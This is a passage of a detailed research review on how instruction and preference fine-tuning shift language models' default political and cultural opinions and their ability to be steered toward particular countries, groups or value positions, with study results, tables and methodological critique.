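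Aldahoul and colleagues also found that tuning made the answers more consistent across questions. They scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then took the variance over the questions, which is separate from within-country spread. The median voter's variance is about 0.79, a 73/27 split between the two sides, and strong partisans average 0.61, or about 81/19. The base models were at least as mixed as the median voter, while the tuned ones were about as one-sided as strong partisans.

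Two features of the method probably make the shift look larger than it is. First, it keeps only the most common answer, so a move from 48% to 55% support counts as a complete change of side. Second, a base model may have no opinion to start from. The researchers had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first. The three remaining base models passed this check, with over 85% of their answers unaffected by the order, but a base model near the political centre may still be there because its answers are close to random. The same doubt applies to the 7B base models that started out closer to Nigeria than to the United States.

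Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the partisan lean comes mainly from tuning rather than from the original training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, attribute more influence to the text. They tested Pythia 12B, Falcon2 11B and several checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, sampling 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings. Most of the base models already had recognisable political stances, and in OLMo 3 these persisted through the later stages of training.

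In samples of OLMo 3's training data, documents classified as left-leaning outnumbered those classified as right-leaning by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. The DPO figure is hard to interpret because the effect of a preference pair depends on which response was preferred. The SFT figure is easier to interpret, and it suggests how a training stage could push answers leftward without anyone intending it, although only about 2.6% of the SFT documents had any political lean.

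The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thousands of sampled answers can reveal a slight lean that a handful of most-common answers would miss, and Llama 3.1 70B did lean left before tuning. Base models often seem to have a weak tendency that tuning strengthens and makes consistent. Controlled training runs are a better way to find out which stage sets a model's values.

### Evidence from newer models

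No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the seven-country comparison on newer base and tuned pairs. Several come near it.

In the study closest in design, *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked about facts rather than opinions. Their questions had answers that depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency phone number, and they asked them in 12 languages without naming a country. They compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen, GLM-4, OLMo 3, Falcon 3 and Granite 3, giving both three neutral examples so that the base models would not fail on format. In every family, the tuned versions gave the American answer more often than the base versions when asked in languages other than English.

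Tuned models give more American answers because they list more answers per question, and the two increases correlated at 0.95. For example, a model asked in Korean for a phone code might give the Korean code and then add the American and Japanese ones. Tuning also made the models less likely to favor one country among those that share a language. Neither effect can occur in the same way on a survey question that permits only one option, so although Mor-Lan and colleagues have replicated the American tilt on current models, they have not confirmed that it has the same cause.

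*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compares models' default answers with Indian and American opinion on 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Sarvam-M 24B, a version of Mistral 3.1 24B fine-tuned for Indian users, leaned further toward American opinion than the original Mistral model did. Fine-tuning a model for a country's users evidently does not always bring its default answers closer to that country's opinions.

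*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) finds that models from the United States, Europe and China cluster near Western populations on a standard map of cultural values, whatever their size. The map is based on ten questions in English, and the paper attributes the clustering more to this instrument than to the training data. The paper doesn't compare the tuned models with their base models, so it can't show whether tuning moved them toward Western populations.

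*Whose Norms?* (2026), which examines cases where a cultural norm conflicts with what a person prefers, is an exception to this pattern. Instruction tuning made Llama, and to a lesser degree Qwen, more likely to side with the person, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. If tuning pulled every model toward one Western, individualist outlook, all four should have moved the same way. The common direction in the survey studies may therefore be specific to the topics those surveys cover.

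### What default answers leave open

All these comparisons concern a model's default answers. After tuning, these answers are often closer to Western opinion than to opinion in Jordan or Nigeria, and on American politics they are further left and more consistent than before. Llama 2 Chat matches US opinion 4.5 points better than Jordanian opinion, but we can't infer from that gap how it would answer if asked to speak for Jordanians.

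A model whose default answers have collapsed might still match a country's opinion very well when the prompt names that country, since default collapse can occur without the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues distinguish from it. To find out, researchers have to name the country in the prompt and measure again.

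## Released models before and after fine-tuning: answers under a cue

Santurkar and colleagues ran an early test of how base and tuned models respond to a named population, using groups within the United States instead of countries. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans. They classed four of the models as base, including OpenAI's davinci, and five as tuned, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The companies had published little about how they trained these models, so the classification is partly a guess.

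### American groups in 2023

The steering test used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups (such as Republicans and Jewish people), with the same three prompts as the fidelity score above. Two of the prompts give the group as a survey answer or a self-description, which a base model can continue as text. The third instructs the model to pretend to belong to the group, which suits a tuned model. Keeping the best of the three for each question therefore gives both kinds of model a fair chance.

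With a cue, every model except OpenAI's ada matched the groups somewhat better. The gains were mostly about the same size for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. For example, a model that matched liberals better than conservatives by default still matched liberals better when the prompt named each group in turn. The tuned model text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gaps, so the study is poor evidence that tuning destroys steerability.

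The scoring may also exaggerate the cues' effect. The default score comes from one prompt, but the steered score for each question is the best of three. Suppose the three prompts contained no useful information, and each randomly raised or lowered the score on a question by 0.05. The best of three would still beat the default on about seven questions out of eight, and the average gain would be nearly 0.04. This selection would help every group about equally, so some of the reported improvement may have nothing to do with the groups.

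OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, and by default it usually gave a single option more than 99% of the probability. Its answers resembled the majority view among liberals and moderates, including an approval rate above 99% for Joe Biden. Yet it matched the real spread of opinion poorly, even among the very liberal. Its similarity score was 0.711 for the very liberal and 0.661 for the very conservative, compared with 0.768 and 0.772 for davinci. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if they had compared only majority answers. When one option has nearly all the probability, a cue can barely change the probabilities unless it flips the top answer.

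### Country names and sample answers in newer models

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether more recent tuning has similar effects by comparing the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The title refers to a training method they propose as a remedy, but much of the paper examines problems in existing models.

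Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples only elicit a skill the model already has. A few labelled film reviews, for instance, indicate that the task is to sort reviews into positive and negative, but the correct label for the next review doesn't depend on them. Other examples contain information the model could not get elsewhere, such as how a particular person answered the last twenty survey questions. They call the ability to use this information in-context steerability.

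To measure it, they collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, film ratings and draws from random distributions. The model reads a description of the task and some examples, then predicts the next output. They record whether its top answer is right, and also the loss:

loss = −ln p(actual answer | description, earlier examples)

The loss is low when the model gives the actual answer a high probability, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero. The measurement is repeated with more and more examples in the prompt, and the results are averaged. Three prompt formats were tried on each tuned model and the best one was kept, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain a poor result.

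Across 76 pairings of a model family with a task, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. The printed counts leave one pairing unaccounted for. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference fine-tuning teaches. On eight ordinary benchmarks in the same format, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 pairings and lowered it in 2. Tuned models can evidently still learn from examples when each question has one correct answer.

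A separate test named a country in the prompt but gave no examples. The prompt begins "Responses from a person from this country: Uruguay" and continues with a GlobalOpinionQA question and its lettered options. Sorensen and colleagues took the probability of each letter, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and computed their JSD from the country's real answers. The JSD measures fidelity, and lower values mean a closer match.

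| JSD from national opinion | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 |

The tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen matched national opinion about as well as a model that always gives the same answer to a question, if 55% of the country's people share that answer. Such a model would have a JSD of about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, a JSD of 0.27 would correspond to an answer that about 40% of people share.

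Before rescaling, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers across the datasets in this part of the study, while the tuned models put nearly all of it there. A researcher who sampled replies from a base model would have to throw many of them away, but the usable ones would follow national opinion much more closely than the tuned models' replies.

Ambiguous wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the tuned models' poor match. The phrase "a person from this country" has the same ambiguity as GlobalOpinionQA's own country prompt, which could be unfair to the tuned models. But tuning worsened the match at least as much for two other populations, where Sorensen and colleagues used clearer wording. In one task, they told the model that it was "a random survey respondent" with a given political affiliation and asked how likely it was to read a certain book.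 Tuning raised Gemma's JSD on this task from 0.063 to 0.328. In another, they described the model as "a randomly selected UK resident" and asked about British policy, and tuning raised Gemma's JSD from 0.147 to 0.436.

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that tuning made the match worse on all seven datasets. Their figures contain one exception among the 21 comparisons, in which the tuned Llama reproduced random draws from an urn better than its base version did.

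### Overconfidence or lost knowledge

A fine-tuned model could match a country's opinions poorly because it no longer has accurate information about the people there, or because it has that information but puts too much probability on one answer. A test on individual World Values Survey respondents helps to separate these explanations. The prompt contains up to 21 of a person's answers, and the model predicts the next one.

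| | Accuracy, base → tuned | Loss, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.015 → 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its predictions and how often those predictions are correct. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. Sorensen and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins by probability, compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps.

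Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, while the loss more than doubled for Gemma and Qwen. The typical probability that each model assigned to a person's actual answer (the geometric mean, calculated from the loss) fell from 22% to under 2% for Gemma, from about 18% to just over 1% for Qwen, and from 21% to 17% for Llama.

Ignorance alone wouldn't produce losses above 4. Many of the questions list eight options, counting codes such as "No answer" and "Not asked". A model that had lost all information about people's opinions and spread its probability evenly over eight options would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. To do twice as badly, a model has to be confident and wrong. Part of the loss could come from format, because the loss is measured over the full text of the answer, but Gemma and Qwen still produced the right text nearly as often as before.

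The urn task is even better evidence because the model needs no knowledge of the world. The prompt lists the contents of an urn, for example one red ball, two blue, four orange and six yellow, and asks the model to draw a ball at random and name its colour. Although the prompt contains the correct distribution, tuning raised the JSD from 0.071 to 0.185 for Gemma and from 0.059 to 0.198 for Qwen. If a model can't reproduce odds given in the prompt, its failure to reproduce Uruguayan opinion is weak evidence of what it has learned about Uruguay.

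Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Sharpening a distribution makes the top answer more probable without changing which answer is on top, so it has no effect on accuracy. Yet accuracy fell significantly in 35 of the 76 pairings, which means tuning must have put a worse answer on top in those cases. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that tuning gives a model very strong priors, which a handful of examples cannot override. This would fit the theory above, in which a large enough reward gap both makes the model more certain and reverses its top answer for populations that disagree.

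A researcher can reduce overconfidence by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution by dividing all the log-odds by a constant, but no temperature setting can correct a wrong top answer.

Llama doesn't fit the general pattern very well, since its tuned version was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five tasks with calibration figures. The prompt may be part of the reason, because the tuned Llama did best with the plain format designed for base models, while Gemma and Qwen did best with a long chat instruction. But in the country test all three tuned models received the same kind of prompt, and Llama's JSD still rose the least. The harm seems to depend on how a developer tunes its model, but three families are too few to identify which part of the tuning causes it. Sorensen and colleagues tested only each developer's base and final models, so they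 can't say whether SFT or preference fine-tuning caused the harm. They suggest comparing checkpoints next.

### What the models knew about the country

The World Values Survey test is less about nations than its source suggests, because it measures how well a model matches one person. A model can do that well without reproducing the distribution of opinion in that person's country. The test's description, "response ~ question + options", names no country. In the example that Sorensen and colleagues print, the respondent's ethnic group carries the code "RS" for Serbia, and the mother's education is in Serbian. A model could work out the nationality from these details, but other respondents may offer fewer clues.

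A third test used in-context examples from a whole country. The model saw the percentages for several GlobalOpinionQA questions and had to write out the percentages for the next one, so its output was a verbalised distribution. The loss rose from 14.4 to 21.5 for Gemma, from 14.4 to 20.9 for Qwen and from 14.7 to 15.6 for Llama. (These figures are larger because each covers a whole list of percentages.)

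This format should suit a tuned model, which can put all its probability on one reply and still report that a country is divided. The higher loss shows that Gemma and Qwen often put high probability on the wrong figures, but not how far off those figures were. If the survey figure is 38%, a model that puts nearly all its probability on 37% can have as high a loss as one that puts it on 90%, even though 37% is an excellent estimate.

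The cue may also have failed to name the country. The prompt printed in the appendix contains the line "Country: {country}", with a placeholder where the name should be. If the models received the prompt in that form, they had to infer the country from the other percentages.

### Why tuned models did better at personas

Preference fine-tuning looks much less harmful in another study. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked models to write statements from the point of view of a described person. One prompt describes a political liberal who opposes military expansion, then asks for statements that this person would agree with but others might not. Liu and colleagues combined six demographic labels (liberal, conservative, black, white, male and female) with 60 views from Pew surveys and collected 50 statements per persona.

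GPT-4 then classified each statement as supporting the assigned view or the opposite one. Its classifications closely matched those of human annotators on 1,200 statements. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that support the assigned view. Models with only SFT averaged 81.1%, models with DPO 87.8% and models with RLHF 90.3%.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner than the comparison with RLHF because it uses the Tülu 2 models, at 7 and 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. The RLHF models were Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained on different data. Liu and colleagues tested no base models, so they measured the gain against models that could already follow instructions.

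They also looked at personas whose views are unusual for their group, such as a conservative who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Models sometimes ignored the stated view and argued for stricter enforcement. For political personas, the average score was 92.5% when the label and the view matched and 75.9% when they clashed. DPO raised the score for the clashing personas from 63.8% to 69.5% in the smaller Tülu model and from 75.6% to 81.5% in the larger one. If preference fine-tuning taught models to fall back on stereotypes, these scores should have fallen.

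However, DPO also made the statements more alike. Liu and colleagues converted each statement into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of statements for the same persona. After DPO, diversity fell from 0.522 to 0.431 in the smaller Tülu model and from 0.535 to 0.478 in the larger one. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest steerability of all the models and by far the lowest diversity, at 0.186. The calculation includes only statements that support the assigned view, so lower diversity means a narrower range of arguments and topics, not a change in the balance between supporters and opponents.

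They also found that a model's default answer to a survey question barely predicts how well it can write for either side. Models wrote better for the side they had picked in the multiple-choice version 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A lean in a model's default answers therefore need not stop it from writing for the opposite view when the prompt spells that view out, which partly answers a question left open by comparisons of default answers.

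The results of the two studies can be set side by side:

| Test | Cue | Output | What the score measures | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues, GlobalOpinionQA | Country name | Option letters | Closeness to the country's distribution | Worse than base |
| Sorensen and colleagues, World Values Survey | One person's earlier answers | Answer text | Probability of the person's next answer | Slightly less accurate, much more overconfident in two of three families |
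| Liu and colleagues | Group label and a stated view | Free text | Support for the stated view | DPO and RLHF better than SFT |

The type of cue doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because a country name is a label, like "liberal", and tuned models still did worse with it. But Liu and colleagues also state the view in the prompt, so a model can succeed by writing what the prompt asks for, even if it can't predict what liberals think. Their test measures how well a model responds in a requested direction, and a perfect model would score 100%. Training that makes a model's answers more definite will therefore tend to raise its persona score and make its answers match a divided country's opinions less closely.

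Output format may also matter. Writing a paragraph in favour of a policy is closer to what developers tune models to do than choosing a multiple-choice answer on behalf of a random Uruguayan. Neither study used the same cue with both formats, so the size of this effect is unknown. The studies also have different starting points. Most of the damage Sorensen and colleagues found may occur during SFT, with DPO then making models better at following a persona without repairing that damage.

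A more important gap is that average JSD does not show whether a tuned model's answers change with the country name. A model could reach a JSD of 0.27 by giving the same confident answer for Uruguay, Jordan and Japan, as a strong reward that ignores the cue would produce. It could also reach 0.27 by giving each country's majority answer with complete confidence, which is closer to a caricature. The TVD between a model's answers for different countries could distinguish these cases. The nearly unchanged accuracy in the World Values Survey test is weak evidence for the caricature, because the tuned models' top answers still matched individual people's answers about as well as before. The evidence is weak because a model could also reach 40% accuracy by choosing answers that are common everywhere.

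### Asking in another language

Comparisons of base and tuned models under a language cue are harder to interpret. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven pairs of base and chat models in English, French and Chinese. Three pairs come from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

Bladon and Bent measured which countries a model favours, not whether it agrees with the people who live there. Their scenarios describe disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters foreign airspace, the other country shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the flight was deliberate. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent filled the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries, swapped the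 order of the names, and kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually gave consistent results. The score is in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in a country's favour.

In English, tuning changed the scores greatly. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was nearly neutral about China, scoring −0.15, while the chat version scored +2.91. The three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias comes from tuning, but accept that the base models might have leanings that this kind of question does not reveal.

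Prompting in Chinese gives less consistent results. The table shows how much each model's score for China changed when the prompt switched from English to Chinese.

| Change in favour toward China | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | +0.22 | +0.88 |
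| GLM 4 9B | +0.81 | +0.25 |

All seven base models and five of the seven chat models moved toward China. Bladon and Bent found no statistically reliable difference between the two groups (p = 0.66). Their test measures whether tuning strengthens movement toward China specifically, so movements in opposite directions cancel out.

Responsiveness here is the average size of the change in log-odds, regardless of direction. It was 0.93 for the chat models and 0.32 for the base models, and six of the seven families moved further after tuning. This is some evidence against the idea that tuning makes models insensitive to the language of the prompt. But log-odds exaggerate the movements of confident models, and the chat models were generally more one-sided to begin with.

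Mistral, the only French model, is the most striking case. Its chat version scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French, or odds of about 4 to 1 against France in English and about 3 to 2 in its favour in French. The English score is shaky because the model assigned only 9% of its probability to the two permitted letters, compared with about 60% in French. Bladon and Bent describe Mistral as the only chat model that favours France in any language, but in their table five others also have positive scores in French, and Gemma's is higher than Mistral's.

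Bladon and Bent had Claude, Anthropic's model, translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and into French in the style of Agence France-Presse. A chat model that becomes more favourable to China may be responding to the Xinhua style, so a survey question in ordinary Chinese might have less effect.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuned models tilt toward American answers, which suggests a different conclusion about language cues. Tuning could plausibly have both effects. A question about an emergency number doesn't name a country, so a tuned model can default to the United States, whereas each of Bladon and Bent's scenarios names two countries and makes the model choose between them. Survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA usually name no country when researchers use only a language cue, so they are more like the emergency-number question.

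## Controlled training runs: what one-sided training does to other outlooks

When a developer's tuned model does worse than its base model, outsiders can't tell which part of the training is responsible. Dierking and colleagues avoid this problem by doing the training themselves. They push a model toward one side of a disagreement about values, keep everything else fixed, and test at intervals whether it can still take the other side when asked.

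### The experiment

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. It covers six dimensions Geert Hofstede proposed for describing differences between national cultures. Each dimension has two poles, such as individualism and collectivism, and each question offers two actions, one for each pole. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible, which separates people who want predictability from people who tolerate uncertainty. Either answer is reasonable, so a model should be able to give either on request.

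The researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole of each dimension, which makes twelve runs. They used SFT on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini, at least, was already tuned, so its runs show the effect of adding one-sided training to OpenAI's own.

The training prompts mention neither pole. They tell the model not to assume a nationality and to answer from the perspective it would normally take. The researchers set aside 1,536 questions for testing, made up of all the questions about work and family and a third of those on other topics.

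At each checkpoint they ran three tests:

1. **Default.** The prompt gives no outlook. The score is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained pole.
2. **Steering.** The prompt states a principle, for example to put personal choice first, and orders the model to follow it even against its own preference. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both poles' principles when it gets them in turn.
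3. **Recognition.** The prompt states a principle and asks which of the two actions fits it better. A question counts as recognised only if the model is right for both poles.

The steering score measures how often a model's answer changes in the required direction. A model that ignores the principle gives the same answer both times and scores 0%, while one that flips a coin each time scores about 25%.

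Dierking and colleagues also removed the answer options and let the models reply in a few sentences. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the position in each reply on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint.

### Defaults collapse first

Under SFT, all three models chose the trained pole on nearly every test question within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. The steering scores fell more slowly, but they fell a long way. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 over its twelve runs, each of which lasted between 1,314 and 1,524 updates:

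| | Start | Update 48 | Update 1,314 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: steerable questions | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Free-form default (7 = trained pole) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Free-form, told to take the opposite pole (7 = opposite pole) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

By the end of training, Llama chose the trained pole by default on every test question. The default starts at exactly 4.00 because the two runs for each dimension train toward opposite poles and cancel out.

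The effect was just as strong on topics the models had not seen in training. Only about 1% of the work and family questions were still steerable after training. The models had apparently learned a general preference for one side of the dimension, not just answers about travel or school.

The formula for the ideal solution can't account for this, because the training prompts mentioned no principle, yet the answers to prompts that did mention one still changed almost completely. One-sided training evidently weakened the effect of the cue.

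Steerability fell much less in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. At update 1,314, Llama almost always picked the trained option, whichever principle the prompt gave. But when the prompt told it to argue for the opposite pole in its own words, its answers still leaned toward that pole, with an average score of 4.89. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form steerability stayed high for most of the run and dropped only at the last two checkpoints. A researcher who tested these models only with multiple-choice questions would wrongly conclude that they could no longer express the other side at all.

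The researchers scored multiple-choice answers by the probabilities of the letters A and B. Three of the twelve trained Llamas put almost no probability on either letter, so their scores are based on a tiny share of the total probability. This problem matters little here, because steerability was also 0.9% or lower in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability.

### Stronger and weaker training

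The DPO runs are the best evidence that a model can lose its neutral default without losing its steerability. Dierking and colleagues varied β, which sets how far training can move the model from its starting point. The default collapsed almost completely at every value they tried. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at the weakest setting (β = 0.5), but both fell below 25% at the strongest (β = 20).

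GPT-4.1 mini's default answers were nearly the same at both ends of this range, so they did not indicate how steerable the model was.

The RLHF runs are harder to interpret. The share of trained-pole defaults rose from 52% at a β of 5 to 69% at 20 and was around 90% from 50 upward. Multiple-choice steerability declined over training at every β, and faster when β was larger. Free-form steerability also fell with the length of training, but the runs with weak pressure ended up less steerable (4.31 at a β of 10) than the run with the strongest pressure (5.38 at 1,000).

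A likely reason is that the researchers' RLHF objective uses only the relative probabilities of the two answers. Its penalty therefore keeps the ratio between the answers near its starting value but doesn't stop probability from shifting to other text. At a β of 10, the trained models put only 13% of their probability on the two letters, compared with at least 91% before training, and the judge accepted only 69% of their free-form replies as real answers. The training may have damaged these models more generally. Ordinary RLHF penalises drift over the whole response, so the free-form results at low β are probably weak evidence about its effects.

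### When a quarter of the annotators disagree

The runs described so far used unanimous preference data. For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on data in which 25% or 45% of the questions, chosen at random, had the opposite label.

With 25% dissent, the reward models scored the majority's pole higher on 92% to 100% of the training questions, so their scores must have contradicted most of the dissenting labels they were trained on. At the highest β, the language models then chose the majority's pole by default on 93% of the test questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With 45% dissent, the reward gaps were tiny, at most about 0.01, and that share fell to 70%.

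This is a real example of the pooling the theory describes. Each question had only one label, so the reward model's training data contained no disagreements about the same question. The model generalised across questions and learned that one side was usually preferred. If a quarter of the annotators came from one country and consistently disagreed with the rest, their view could disappear from the model's defaults in the same way.

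### "Can't" or "won't"

A model may fail to follow a steering instruction because it can't identify the answer the instruction calls for, or because it gives its trained answer even though it can identify the one called for. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. The recognition test separates them because its prompt is nearly the same as the steering prompt, apart from the task. A failure counts as "won't" if the model recognises the answers that match the principle but doesn't give them when steered, and as "can't" if it does neither.

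Most failures were "can't" failures. During training, recognition and steerability usually fell together, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed.

The researchers then tried to repair recognition by training the final SFT versions of Llama only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles. By the end, recognition had risen from 11% to 94% and steerability from 0.9% to 95%, although the new training contained no steering prompts. Both scores were above 90% after a small number of updates. The models still chose the originally trained pole by default on 90% of the test questions. This default held in most runs, but it dropped to 35% in the run trained toward short-term orientation.

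Free-form steering also recovered, reaching 6.63 in both directions, which is higher than before any training. However, some of the repaired models had trouble writing proper answers, and in one run the judge accepted only 21% of the answers.

Dierking and colleagues accept that some of the improvement may be transfer between two closely related tasks, because the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly. They also say the experiment doesn't establish that the loss of recognition causes the loss of steerability.

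The word "can't" seems too strong. A model that had lost the meaning of individualism would answer at random and score about 25% on recognition, but Llama scored 11%. To do worse than chance, it must often have given the same answer for both principles, presumably the trained one. Llama had probably learned to answer the dilemma itself and ignore the rest of the prompt, rather than lost the knowledge. Its quick recovery and its continued ability to argue for the opposite pole in free-form answers support this explanation. If so, recognition training worked because it made the right answer depend on the principle in the prompt, which taught the model to use that principle again.

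Llama's results before training also fit poorly with the idea that steering depends on recognition. The model could be steered on 88% of the questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so on at least 12% of the questions it followed both principles without passing the test.

### The same test with survey majorities

In a smaller replication, Dierking and colleagues replaced Hofstede's poles with the majority positions of real groups in Pew surveys of Americans, pairing very liberal Democrats with very conservative Republicans, and atheists with Protestants. They reduced each question to two sides and kept it only if the paired groups' majorities disagreed and each majority was larger than 65%. This left 719 political and 97 religious questions. They repeated the SFT runs toward each group, then the recognition training.

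| | Starting model | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEval: steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| CDEval: recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics: steerable | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Politics: recognised | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion: steerable | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| Religion: recognised | 14% | 19% | 78% |

The replication is closer to the question of national opinion, because the model has to know what a group thinks rather than read it from a stated principle. It confirms that one-sided training reduces steerability, but the loss is much smaller. The starting model was already bad at the task. It gave the liberal group's answer by default on 82% of the political test questions, and fewer than half of them were steerable.

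It also breaks the link between recognition and steering. On the political questions, SFT raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Whatever one-sided training does to steering here, it can't be working through lost recognition. (The religious test had only 50 questions, so a change of a few points there means little.)

Recognition training helped in both cases and left the models more steerable than they had been at the start. The same training would be worth trying with countries.

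### How far this is from ordinary fine-tuning

No developer trains a chat model only on a few hundred questions with the same kind of answer. Real fine-tuning data contain many requests to write in a certain style, play a role or follow a principle, and these reward the model for using what the prompt says. If a little recognition training can undo the damage, a normal mixture of instructions may prevent most of it. I therefore take the fall from 88% to 0.9% as proof that the effect exists, but as a poor guide to its size in released models. Dierking and colleagues say they don't mean to characterise deployed systems.

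The poles are not national profiles either. Hofstede's dimensions began as contrasts between countries, but the steering prompt describes a principle without naming a population, and the experiment doesn't compare CDEval answers with anyone's real opinions. The steering score also counts only which option gets the higher probability. A move from 45% to 55% counts the same as a move from 1% to 99%, so the experiment measures neither fidelity nor within-country spread. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

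### Which stage sets a model's default opinions

One-sided SFT alone was enough to produce every effect above, which raises the question of whether SFT or preference fine-tuning is the one-sided stage in normal training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' default opinions through both stages using ordinary public datasets.

They started from base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). For SFT they used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. Then they applied preference fine-tuning with two public sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint the models answered 550 open questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.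 The prompts named no population, so the study measures only the models' default answers.

SFT changed the answers early in training, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training the smaller Llama on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and left the neutral share unchanged. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration, but their examples differ in the same way. Among those related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral, often because the chatbot had declined to take a side, and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

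Preference fine-tuning then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, which slightly understates them, since support for climate action rose 27 points under SimPO, a variant of DPO, on UltraFeedback. But the general pattern holds, and they explain it well. When they classified the preferred and rejected responses in the two datasets, most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so the training provided little signal to shift the model's opinions.

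To test this explanation, the researchers built preference data in which the two answers to each prompt expressed very different values. Another model wrote one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and the researchers marked the same side as preferred throughout. DPO now had a strong effect. In the small Llama trained on WildChat, support for immigration rose by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as preferred, and opposition rose by 46 points when the opposed answers were.

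RLHF with the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, barely moved the same model, by 2 points or less in support. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for leaving the starting model. It isn't a general property of RLHF, though, because in their results for models that began with Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 42 points. (The sizes of the shifts they print for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen are identical in every cell, although the timings differ, so one set of sizes is presumably a copying error.)

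These findings make it hard to attribute a model's outlook to RLHF in particular. SFT alone can set a model's default opinions, as Ryan and colleagues' comparison already suggested for the Yi model, and can also destroy its steerability if the examples are one-sided enough. The outcome seems to depend on how consistently the training data favour one opinion, and the data at any stage can be one-sided.

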